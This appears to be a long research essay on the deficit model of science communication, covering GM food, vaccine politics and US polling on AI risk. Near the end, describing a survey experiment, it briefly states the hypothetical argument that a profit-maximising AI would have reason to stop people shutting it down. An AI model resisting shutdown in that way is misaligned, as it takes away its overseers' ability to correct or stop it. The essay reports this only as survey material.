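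The results from other countries were less consistent. Opponents in France and Germany also rated their understanding more highly and scored lower on a genetics quiz, but the difference in quiz scores was not statistically significant. Fernbach and colleagues think their samples of about 500 people per country missed a real effect, because in a 2005 European survey, people with lower scores were more opposed in 20 of 25 countries.

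Another 499 Americans answered the same questions about climate change. Neither test scores nor self-rated understanding was significantly related to rejecting the scientific consensus. Among liberals and moderates, people who knew less were further from the consensus, as with genetically modified food. Conservatives did not show this pattern, and if anything those who knew more were further from the consensus.

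In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) extended the test to seven issues, including vaccination, nuclear power, homeopathy and evolution, and then to COVID-19 vaccines and measures such as masks. Overall, people furthest from the scientific consensus again knew least and thought they knew most, but the pattern was weaker on politically divided issues such as climate change. This fits Kahan's finding that people can know what climate scientists think without accepting it.

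### What people mean when they say they understand

People rated their understanding of modified food, but Fernbach's test covered questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. An opponent who has read a lot about herbicides and seed patents could honestly claim to understand modified food and still do badly on the test. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, since 73% of people in a follow-up study gave health or food safety as their main reason for opposition, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to give that reason.

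Other studies differ on which side is more confident. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* (2016), people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that modified food is safe. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* (2019) is closer to Fernbach's result. About 21% of the people most confident in their knowledge were extremely negative, compared with 10% to 14% of the less confident.

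Both results are possible if confidence is high at both ends of the range of attitudes. Fernbach's data show a small rise in self-rated understanding among people with almost no opposition, which a straight-line fit hides. The pattern was clearer in a British survey reported in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023). People with strongly negative and strongly positive attitudes to genetics both believed they understood it well, but only the most positive were right. Confidence will therefore seem to go with acceptance in a sample with many enthusiasts and with rejection in one with many opponents.

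People who overestimate their knowledge can be well educated. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers' knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that Koreans who did so tended to have more education and higher incomes, had seen more negative information about modified food, and saw more risk in it. Some of this overconfidence may come from reading a lot of one-sided information, which can make people feel well informed without helping them on a genetics quiz. Asking people how much they have heard about a technology can likewise measure one-sided exposure rather than knowledge.

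### Three weeks of lessons

Fernbach's team concluded that the people who most need teaching will be the least open to it, and may first have to notice the gaps in their own knowledge. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) taught people anyway.

The researchers first ran surveys with a 14-question quiz on genetic modification. Among 677 Americans, after allowing for other factors, quiz scores had a correlation of 0.27 with attitudes to modified food, compared with 0.15 for general science knowledge and 0.01 for political orientation. Quiz scores also predicted attitudes in smaller samples from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

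A preference for natural food was much more strongly correlated with acceptance of modified food (−0.57) than any kind of knowledge was. The correlation is strong partly because wanting natural food is close to not wanting modified food. But it suggests that many people who learn how modification works could still prefer to avoid it.

In the experiment, the team randomly assigned 231 American undergraduates to one of two three-week online courses with one short lesson a week. One course taught genetics and how scientists modify organisms, and the other taught nutrition. The team deliberately did not say in the genetics lessons whether modified food was safe, because earlier attempts to persuade people of its safety and benefits had left opinion more polarized. The table shows averages for the 160 students in the main analysis, before the course and in the week after it ended.

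| Measure | Genetics course, before and after | Nutrition course, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable attitude to modified food | 4.60, 5.06 | 4.52, 4.55 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67, 3.07 | 3.64, 3.52 |
| Correct answers out of 14 | 4.77, 6.32 | 4.48, 5.20 |

Afterwards, the genetics students were 0.41 standard deviations more favorable than the nutrition students. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 66% of the genetics students were more favorable than the average nutrition student. This effect is much larger than the 97% message's effect on people's climate beliefs, though producing it took an hour of work over three weeks.

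This is one of the best results the deficit model has, but it's not obvious that knowledge explains the whole change in attitude. The genetics students' quiz scores rose by only about 0.8 of a question more than the nutrition students' scores, or a third of a standard deviation. Based on the survey of 677 people, a difference in knowledge of that size would correspond to a difference in attitude of about 0.07 standard deviations. The actual change in attitude was about five times as large. The quiz may have missed most of what the students learned. Three weeks of calm videos may also have made a strange technology feel ordinary, or the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

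The genetics course changed the students' stated opinions but apparently not their gut reactions. The team used a speeded sorting task to test how readily students associated modified and organic food with pleasant or unpleasant things, and the course did not change those associations.

The experiment offers modest evidence that opponents can be taught. Students who began with negative attitudes, or with a strong preference for natural food, did not change significantly less than others, and those who initially knew least learned most. But 160 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and McPhetres and colleagues added this analysis only after reviewers asked for it. They also did not follow the students beyond the fifth week, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

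### Opponents who say that no evidence would matter

Some opponents say they would ban genetic engineering whatever its risks and benefits. In 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin asked a sample of Americans about "genetically engineering plants and animals". They classed opponents as "absolutist" if those people agreed that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The team later asked the same question in three countries. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports those results, but the team appears to have presented the same data in the 2019 talk, so they are not evidence about opinion today.

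| Sample | Not opposed | Opposed, not absolutist | Opposed, absolutist | Absolutists among opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 36% | 19% | 46% | 71% |
| United States, later survey | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93% |

If these people mean what they say, the deficit model cannot apply to them, because teaching them about safety would not address their objection. Scott and colleagues think disgust is an important part of the reason they object. They asked people to imagine, for example, someone eating tomatoes with genes inserted to keep them fresh longer. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolutists rated their disgust at 5.5 on average, other opponents at 4.4 and supporters at 2.6. The team suspects that the left and right both value naturalness but for different reasons, because people on the left feel connected to nature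 and people on the right see it as God's creation. That would help explain why a moral objection is so common without dividing the parties.

There are good reasons not to take the answers literally. The question included animals, and a person might object to engineering a cow but not a tomato. People also seem to give absolute answers to this kind of question easily. When the team asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72% of people were absolutists, and it is hard to believe that so many would still object if the benefits were enormous. Many opponents of modified food probably eat it regularly, since modified corn and soybeans are in a lot of packaged food in the United States.

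Critics also argue that opponents of modified food are thinking about harm. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reanalyzed the 2013 data and found that perceived risk explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* argues that people oppose modified food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value. If so, information would be much more likely to change their minds. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, also dispute that the emotion involved is disgust. In their data, a tendency to feel creeped out by strange things predicted absolutism, but a tendency to feel disgust did not.

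Scott's team anticipated part of this. People often judge how risky something is by how it makes them feel, so a person may call modified food dangerous *because* it disgusts them. If so, holding perceived risk constant removes some of the effect of disgust. Kahan made a similar reply about group loyalty and prior beliefs. The survey cannot show whether the feeling or the belief came first.

Scott's team ran an experiment that could have shown whether arguments reduce absolutism, but it was too small. They had 355 people recruited online rate ten arguments for modified food, including that it could prevent blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency. Some answered the absolutism questions before reading the arguments and others afterwards. The share of absolutists was 35% in the first group and 29% in the second, which is not a significant difference. If the groups were roughly equal in size,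 the margin of error on that difference is about ten points either way, so the arguments could have had no effect or converted over a third of the absolutists.

By 2019 the team was more optimistic about persuasion. Inbar and colleagues reported in their talk that particular messages, those answering the moral objection, did reduce opposition. A campaigner acting on this finding would talk less about toxicity studies and more about whether changing a plant's genes is wrong in itself.

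## Vaccines: from scattered doubt to a party divide

In 2019, 79% of Republicans thought healthy children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. By October 2025, only 52% did, according to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025), while Democrats' support barely changed. Researchers found no new danger from the vaccine in those six years, and American doctors had been giving it routinely since the 1970s.

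Party used to be a poor predictor of whether someone doubted vaccines, as with doubts about genetically modified food. Vaccines show how a question about risk can become a sign of group membership while the science stays much the same.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

Something similar had already happened on a smaller scale with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the vaccine for all girls aged 11 or 12. Several states considered requiring it for school, but political opposition blocked the requirement in every state but one (Medical Xpress, 2013).

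Like HPV, hepatitis B spreads through sex and causes cancer. Yet when the CDC recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children, there was no such controversy, and most states adopted the recommendation. While legislators were fighting over the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of American children were getting the one for hepatitis B.

The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* attributes the difference to how parents heard about each vaccine. Most parents learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from pediatricians, who usually recommended it regardless of their own politics. Most learned about the HPV vaccine from cable news and other partisan outlets, which showed experts from opposing political camps arguing over state laws.

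The manufacturer, Merck, helped cause this. It wanted to secure its market before a competitor's vaccine won approval, so it campaigned for state legislatures to require the vaccine instead of leaving the decision to health officials. Merck also sought fast-track approval, which limited the vaccine to girls at first because only they could get cervical cancer. Many people therefore first heard of the vaccine through proposals to require 12-year-old girls to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted disease.

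This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two vaccines that differ in other ways. Most American children get the hepatitis B vaccine as infants, when their parents have less reason to think about sex, and boys get it as well as girls. It is also impossible to test how the public would have reacted to a quieter launch in 2006. Part of the explanation does have experimental support. The Cultural Cognition Project cites an experiment by Gollust and colleagues (2010) in which hearing about the political conflict weakened people's usual confidence in health experts.

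The parties still differ over the HPV vaccine. In a 2025 survey reported by Medical Economics (2025), 76% of Democratic parents with a child aged nine or older said the child had received the vaccine or probably would, compared with 51% of Republican parents. Parents who opposed it often gave moral or religious reasons about sex. Some of the partisan gap may date from the COVID-19 pandemic, which made Republicans warier of several vaccines.

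### The same argument from different experts

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested the effect of the messenger directly. In 2007 they told 1,538 American adults that some public health experts favored vaccinating all girls against HPV and others opposed it. Some participants then rated the vaccine's risks and benefits immediately, while others first read an argument for vaccination and one against. Both arguments used the same fact. The supporter pointed out that the vaccine covered the HPV types that caused 70% of the cancers, and the opponent pointed out that it missed the types that caused the other 30%.

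A larger group read the same arguments next to photographs of two invented professors and lists of their books. One professor, credited with *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, was meant to look like a hierarchical individualist, and the other, credited with *People Before Profit!*, like an egalitarian communitarian. The team had already checked that people guessed the professors' values correctly, and it assigned professors to arguments at random.

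The table shows the estimated ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher number means more risk and less benefit.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named expert | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each group's own expert takes the side it leans toward | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
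| Each group's own expert takes the opposite side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Hierarchical individualists were more worried about the vaccine, although they worry less about the climate. Kahan's team had predicted this, reasoning that giving the vaccine seems to condone sex outside traditional norms and that mandating it interferes with private choices.

Balanced arguments widened the gap by 0.41 points, but they also made both groups more worried, raising the average rating by half a point. Watching experts argue over the vaccine may therefore have hurt its reputation as much as cultural division did.

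The last three rows are less certain than they look because they come from a statistical model that assumes a steady effect of having similar values, not from averages of the people who saw each pairing. The fall in the gap from 0.83 to 0.16 has a margin of error of nearly half a point. Swapping the experts clearly brought the groups closer together, but they may not have come close to agreeing.

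The deficit model does not easily explain this result, because the information was identical and only the speaker changed. People may have been protecting an identity, but someone who cannot check a medical claim might also reasonably rely on the expert whose priorities seem closest to their own. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find out why similar values made an expert more convincing, and they suggest testing whether such experts seem more honest or more knowledgeable.

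A real version of the swap took place in Texas that same year. Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor, ordered that schoolgirls get the HPV vaccine, and observers thought this might soften conservative opposition elsewhere. It then emerged that Merck had donated to Perry's re-election campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. Kahan's team concluded that deliberately arranging for unexpected messengers to speak was likely to backfire, and recommended debates with people of varied values on both sides.

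### Doubt before the pandemic

Before 2020, most doubt about vaccines had little to do with political camps. *The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes* (Hornsey et al., 2018) reports a survey of 5,323 people in 24 countries. People who believed conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Princess Diana was murdered, tended to have more negative attitudes to vaccines. So did people with hierarchical or individualist worldviews, but ideology mattered less than conspiracy belief. Education made almost no difference, which fits poorly with the deficit model, although years of schooling are a poor measure of what people know about vaccines.

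A correction from health officials may not do much to help parents who already suspect those officials of hiding something. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, gave 1,759 American parents either an unrelated text or one of four messages supporting the MMR vaccine. One message corrected the false claim that the vaccine causes autism. Parents who read this correction were less likely to believe the claim, but no more willing overall to vaccinate a future child. It made parents with the least favorable attitudes to vaccines less willing to do so.

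The other messages did no better. Pictures of children with the diseases increased belief in a link between vaccines and autism, and a story about a baby who nearly died of measles increased belief in serious side effects.

The finding about the most doubtful parents became well known as an example of the backfire effect, which later research on other subjects has mostly failed to find. This finding also calls for caution because each message went to only about 350 parents, of whom the most doubtful were a fraction, and the parents were predicting whether they would vaccinate a hypothetical child. There is stronger evidence that the messages failed to raise intentions to vaccinate in the whole sample than that intentions fell among the most doubtful parents.

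Similar studies have also had disappointing results, though none is an exact repeat. In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, researchers tried three ways of correcting false beliefs about vaccines, and all three failed. These included a booklet that set ten myths beside the facts and a graphic comparing the problems caused by measles with those caused by the vaccine.

In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) gave 585 parents either a correction of the claim that vaccines cause autism or a passage about feeding birds. The correction reduced belief in serious side effects but not belief in the autism link, almost the reverse of what Nyhan's team saw. Some parents also reflected on their most important values. If people reject facts that threaten their sense of who they are, this exercise should make them more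 open to those facts. It did not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents with negative attitudes toward vaccines, and may have weakened those intentions.

### COVID-19

Republicans were less willing than Democrats to get a COVID-19 vaccine even before one was available. In a Pew poll in September 2020, 58% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said they would get a vaccine if it were available. A year later, when all adults were eligible, 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the health research organization KFF that they had received at least one dose. The gap had grown from 14 points to 32, though the first poll measured intention and the second measured reported vaccination.

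This is hard to explain as Republicans simply following their leader. The vaccine was a product of the Trump administration, and many on the right criticized it once the Biden administration was distributing it (Morning Consult, 2025). Republicans were already the more reluctant party while Trump was still president and promising a vaccine.

The gap is also a problem for Kahan's argument that siding with one's group is rational because a mistaken opinion does the individual almost no harm. Someone who wrongly refuses a vaccine may die, so by this argument people should have stayed closer to the evidence on COVID-19 than on climate change. Many Republicans did not. A defender could reply that young, healthy people ran little personal risk, or that people absorb their group's view without weighing how it might harm them. The second reply is plausible, but if it is right, Kahan's argument no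 longer explains much about why people side with their group.

By January 2026, the parties differed over other vaccines. KFF (2026) asked 1,426 adults how confident they were that specific vaccines were safe for children.

| Vaccine | Democrats confident | Republicans confident | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | At least 80% | At least 80% | 20 points at most |
| Hepatitis B | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
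| Flu | About 80% | 52% | About 28 points |
| COVID-19 | 79% | 28% | 51 points |

The hepatitis B vaccine, the uncontroversial one in the earlier comparison, now has a partisan gap too. That same month, the Trump administration had stopped routinely recommending the hepatitis B, flu and COVID-19 vaccines for all children. The gaps are widest for those three, which suggests that people noticed the change. But without earlier figures by party for hepatitis B, its gap could just as well have opened during the pandemic.

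### Childhood vaccines since 2019

How far the divide has spread depends on what pollsters ask. Among Republicans, support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools fell by 27 points between 2019 and 2025. The share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell by only 13 points over a longer period, from 91% in 2016 to 78% in 2025. Many Republicans still think the vaccine is worth having but no longer want schools to require it, so the disagreement is at least as much about government power as about risk.

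The partisan gap probably didn't widen mainly because doubters moved from one party to the other, though such moves can widen a gap without anyone changing their mind about vaccines. Party switching would have left the national total unchanged, but support for the school requirement fell from 82% to 69% of all adults. Support among Democrats would also have risen as doubters left the party, but it stayed roughly level.

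Gallup's figures for late 2026 show a slight recovery in support for childhood vaccination. The share of Americans who call it extremely or very important that parents vaccinate their children fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024, then rose to 72% in October 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*). *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that over seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, but that attitudes are less favorable than in earlier decades, especially among Republicans.

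Walker also writes that only 27% of Republicans gave one of those two answers, down from 52% in 2019. That can't be right, because if Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45% of the sample, the total would be at most 67%, which is lower than the reported figure, even if everyone else had given one of those answers. The 27% is probably the share who answered "extremely important". If so, the share of Republicans who consider childhood vaccination extremely important has roughly halved, but the party has not turned against childhood vaccines.

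Other polls from 2026 also found that most Republicans still accept vaccines. In the spring, *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found 77% support for requiring vaccination for school, with majorities in both parties. Among all adults, 57% called childhood vaccines "very safe", down from 70% in 2022 but slightly above the 54% of 2019. In October, KFF (2026) again found high confidence in many long-standing vaccines among supporters of both parties. The doubters are a large minority of Republicans, and one measure of their number is YouGov's November report, *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026).

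Education has a limited connection with these opinions. In Pew's survey, about two-thirds of people with a postgraduate degree were highly confident that the vaccine schedule was safe, compared with 44% of people who had not gone beyond high school. But the share with low confidence was about the same among people with a four-year degree (19%), some college (21%) and no college (19%), so less educated people were more often unsure but no more likely to be opposed. In the surveys by Pennycook and colleagues, better reasoners in both parties were more favorable to vaccines, so the party divide does not seem to have reversed the effect of reasoning skill, as it may have on climate change.

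### What Czech doctors thought

One of the strongest results in favor of informing people comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had received one or intended to. The team then asked 2,101 members of the public to guess these figures, and the most common guess for each was 50%. The team suspects that journalists gave this impression by pairing each supportive expert with a skeptical one.

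In March the team showed a random half of these people three charts of the doctors' answers, then asked everyone repeatedly until late November whether they had been vaccinated. From July, when all adults were eligible, uptake was between 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts. About 70% to 75% of those who hadn't seen them had received a dose, so the charts persuaded roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have gone without. The difference lasted through November, and the team found no sign, when checking against official certificates, that people were lying to please the researchers.

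This effect is about 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations, the same size as the effect of the 97% message on people's beliefs about the climate. But the climate message barely changed support for action, whereas the Czech charts changed what people did for at least eight months. People had much more to learn about the doctors' views than about those of climate scientists, and a person can act on medical advice without waiting for a government.

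It's less clear how the charts worked. People's average guess of doctors' trust in the vaccines had been 28 points too low, but two weeks later, those who had seen the charts estimated it only about 5 points higher than those who hadn't. They had forgotten most of the correction or never absorbed it. Either a small change in belief had a surprisingly large effect on behavior, or the charts also reassured people in a way that the question about doctors didn't measure.

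Other tests of consensus messages about vaccines have had mixed results. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, American participants who were told of the consensus became more favorable to vaccines and less inclined to believe in a link between vaccines and autism, but the sample was small and unrepresentative. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* reports studies from December 2021. People who thought experts agreed were more supportive of vaccination, but telling people about the agreement did not increase their support. By then most people willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine had already had one, so the messages may have come too late.

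The Czech trial also did not compare supporters of different parties, so it cannot show whether such a message would work across a divide like the American one. In Pew's survey, 66% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans thought the best available evidence influenced medical scientists' research on childhood vaccines most of the time. A chart of scientists' opinions will not persuade someone who thinks the scientists are biased, though people may trust their own doctor more than scientists in general.

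### Which came first

Pew asked Americans the same question about vaccines for years, and Republican answers changed while Democratic answers did not. There is weaker evidence that Republicans changed their opinions because leaders took sides and governments imposed mandates.

The best experimental evidence for the influence of leaders is the study with the invented professors, who were not politicians. The timing of changes in Democrats' trust in the CDC also suggests such an influence. In KFF's polls, 88% of Democrats trusted the agency for information about vaccines in September 2023, under President Biden. Under Trump, that share fell to 64% by September 2025 and to 55% in January 2026, after the agency had cut the number of diseases on the routine schedule from 17 to 11. Democrats may have been reacting to the party in charge, but they could also have judged that the agency was now giving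 worse advice. Republicans' trust did not rise to match. In January, 43% of them trusted the agency, about the same as the previous September.

The timing suggests that COVID-19 vaccine mandates may have reduced Republican support for childhood vaccine requirements. Republican support for the MMR school requirement fell 27 points in all, and 22 of those points were lost between 2019 and 2023, the period in which governments and employers required COVID-19 vaccines. Resentment of those rules could easily have carried over to school rules. But school closures, lockdowns and mask rules happened in the same period, and polls several years apart cannot separate their effects. Mandates also poorly explain the party gap in COVID-19 vaccination. President Biden announced the main federal requirement for large employers in September 2021, days before KFF's interviews, and most people who had received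 a dose by then had done so months earlier.

Judging by the same dates, influence probably ran in both directions. Most of the Republican decline happened before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. Officials then cut the vaccine schedule, acting on doubts that many of their supporters already had. Federal policy may now be deepening those doubts. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes greater official skepticism alongside falling vaccination rates and a major resurgence of measles, although the decline in vaccination also began before Kennedy took office.

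Researchers can best measure how much leaders move opinion while many people do not yet know where their party stands. That time has passed for vaccines, but perhaps not for AI.

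## Public concern about AI since 2018 and whether knowledge predicts it

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, and in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, a third already expected advanced AI to be harmful. Campaigners who want to teach the American public about AI risk are therefore mostly wrong to assume that it is not yet worried.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for GovAI, a research center on AI policy. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 34% expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer whose wording included possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected a good outcome, and 18% did not know.

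The public was already slightly more pessimistic about AI than the experts. In an earlier survey, AI researchers gave, on average, a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome and a 27% chance of an extremely good one. Zhang and Dafoe put both groups on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), where the public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08. If people feared AI too little because they knew less than the experts, the public's average should have been higher than the researchers'.

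AI did rank low as a priority when Zhang and Dafoe had people rate 15 global risks, such as cyberattacks and extreme weather, for how likely they were within ten years and how much damage they would do. People rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging risks, as GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* describes. Zhang and Dafoe noted that some experts rated the danger much higher, and called this "a fruitful area for efforts to educate the public", which is the deficit model applied to AI. They also suggested that people might worry about advanced AI but not expect the harm within ten years, which fits the 34% better.

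### Concern by autumn 2026

Several polls in September 2026 found majorities worried about the most serious dangers of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. In another poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

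Most people also want developers to slow down. In a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, the most popular was to slow down, at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

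These figures don't show a sixfold rise in fear of extinction from the 12% in 2018, because the surveys asked different questions. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to pick the outcome they expected, while Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned, and people can be concerned about an outcome they don't expect. Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to change.

| Answer | Earlier | Latest |
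|---|---|---|
| AI presents significant risks, as opposed to tremendous potential (Research!America) | About 33% in 2020 | 49% in 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

The Gallup figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026. They also show that people had been growing more favorable toward AI until 2025, so opinion has not worsened steadily. None of these questions is about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction has risen since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives.

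Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* has a chart under the heading "As Americans Learn More, They Are Growing More Concerned", but the chart shows only that concern grew. Gallup and Quinnipiac also asked people how much they knew about AI, and their results give the heading little support. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who felt at least somewhat knowledgeable rose only from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while opinion of AI first improved and then soured. Quinnipiac University's trend figures (2026) are more direct evidence against it. The share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, so people did not turn against AI because they felt better informed.

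### Why so few people put AI first

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues, but the results suggest that the two answers are only weakly related. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both. That means about 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding could hide a difference of a few points but is unlikely to hide a large one.

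Someone worried about rent and medical bills could also worry about AI without ranking it in their top two concerns. But people who really expected to die from AI would surely rank it above rent. Many of the 27% probably meant something weaker than that, or had never thought about the question until the pollster asked it.

People may also see AI as more of a danger to others than to themselves. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans said AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. A Clearer Thinking study from October 2025 found the same pattern for AI in general. There, 55% of people rated their concern about AI's effects on society at one of the two highest levels, while 35% did so for its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society.

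This supports the view of Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. In The Argument's discussion of the poll, Jain compared AI to abortion, saying that polls had shown little of the political damage Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Argument interviewed voters in late May and early June 2026, before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll, so the 6% may already be out of date.

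Whether people who know more about AI worry more is a separate question, and the studies disagree about it.

### People who say they know more

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports one of the few studies to look closely at this. Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and tools about reasoning, ran the study with 403 Americans recruited online. Participants first rated how much they knew about AI, then how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, from AI-written junk to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The typical person's average across the 16 problems was 2.63, and three-quarters of participants averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

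The study tested in three ways whether people who said they knew more were more concerned:

- A linear regression, which looks for a steady rise or fall, held constant age, education, religion, politics and several other traits. Self-rated knowledge did not predict concern.
- A rank correlation looks for any consistent rise or fall, even an uneven one. It was −0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero.
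- A quadratic regression looks for a curve, for example if people in the middle worry most. It explained 0.3% of the differences in concern.

With 403 people, the true rank correlation could be about 0.1 higher or lower than the estimate, so the study rules out a strong relation but not a weak one. It also provides little evidence about people at the extremes of knowledge, because only one person claimed no knowledge and ten claimed to be experts. Four of those ten described themselves as world-class experts, which is unlikely in a sample of 403, so some of them probably overrated themselves.

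Ideology did not predict overall concern either. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but not about the other 14 problems. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were a little more concerned. All the traits together explained 8% of the differences in concern. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet been politicized.

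The first section warned that a null result for knowledge can hide opposite effects in two groups. The study did not test for this interaction effect, but its other results make a large one unlikely. If knowledge made progressives more worried and conservatives less worried, well-informed progressives would be the more worried group. For ideology still to make no difference overall, poorly informed conservatives would have to be more worried than poorly informed progressives, and it is hard to think why they would be. (A division confined to a few very well-informed people could have escaped notice.)

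People who worried about one of the 16 problems, such as scams, usually worried about others, such as killer drones. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Some of the 73% who are concerned about human survival may therefore be expressing a general unease about AI rather than a view about extinction. When people compared the problems, superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16, far behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

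### Long and short descriptions

The study also included an experiment in which 200 randomly chosen people read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other 203 read the definition followed by a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the second group read a version of the standard argument, in which an AI told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down. They also read that such a system going wrong "could mean the end of all life on earth".

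People who read the long descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on average, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. took this as evidence that more detail does not meaningfully raise concern, but the experiment was too small to show that. Judging by the study's other figures, the standard deviation of people's average scores was probably about 0.9 points, which would make the difference about 0.16 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2. In the 27-country climate trial, telling people that scientists agree changed their beliefs by only 0.10 standard deviations, but that effect is well established because over 10,000 people took part. The long descriptions may have had no effect or a larger effect than the climate message.

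The result is also an average over all 16 problems, so it could hide an effect limited to answers about superintelligence. Most people had presumably already heard about deepfakes and job losses, but the argument about shutdown was probably new to many of them.

Zhang and Dafoe ran a similar experiment in 2018 on an AI arms race between the United States and China. A message about AI's threat to humanity did not change people's preferences on military spending or cooperation with China, according to GovAI's *Executive summary*. People may have had other reasons for their views on these policies.

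### A poll that seems to disagree

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it. The table gives the answers by self-rated knowledge. The last row gives the average answer, with "very concerned" scored as 3, "somewhat" as 2, "not so concerned" as 1 and "not at all" as 0.

| | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
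|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 79% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Not concerned at all | 10% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Very or somewhat excited | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| Average concern, 0 to 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

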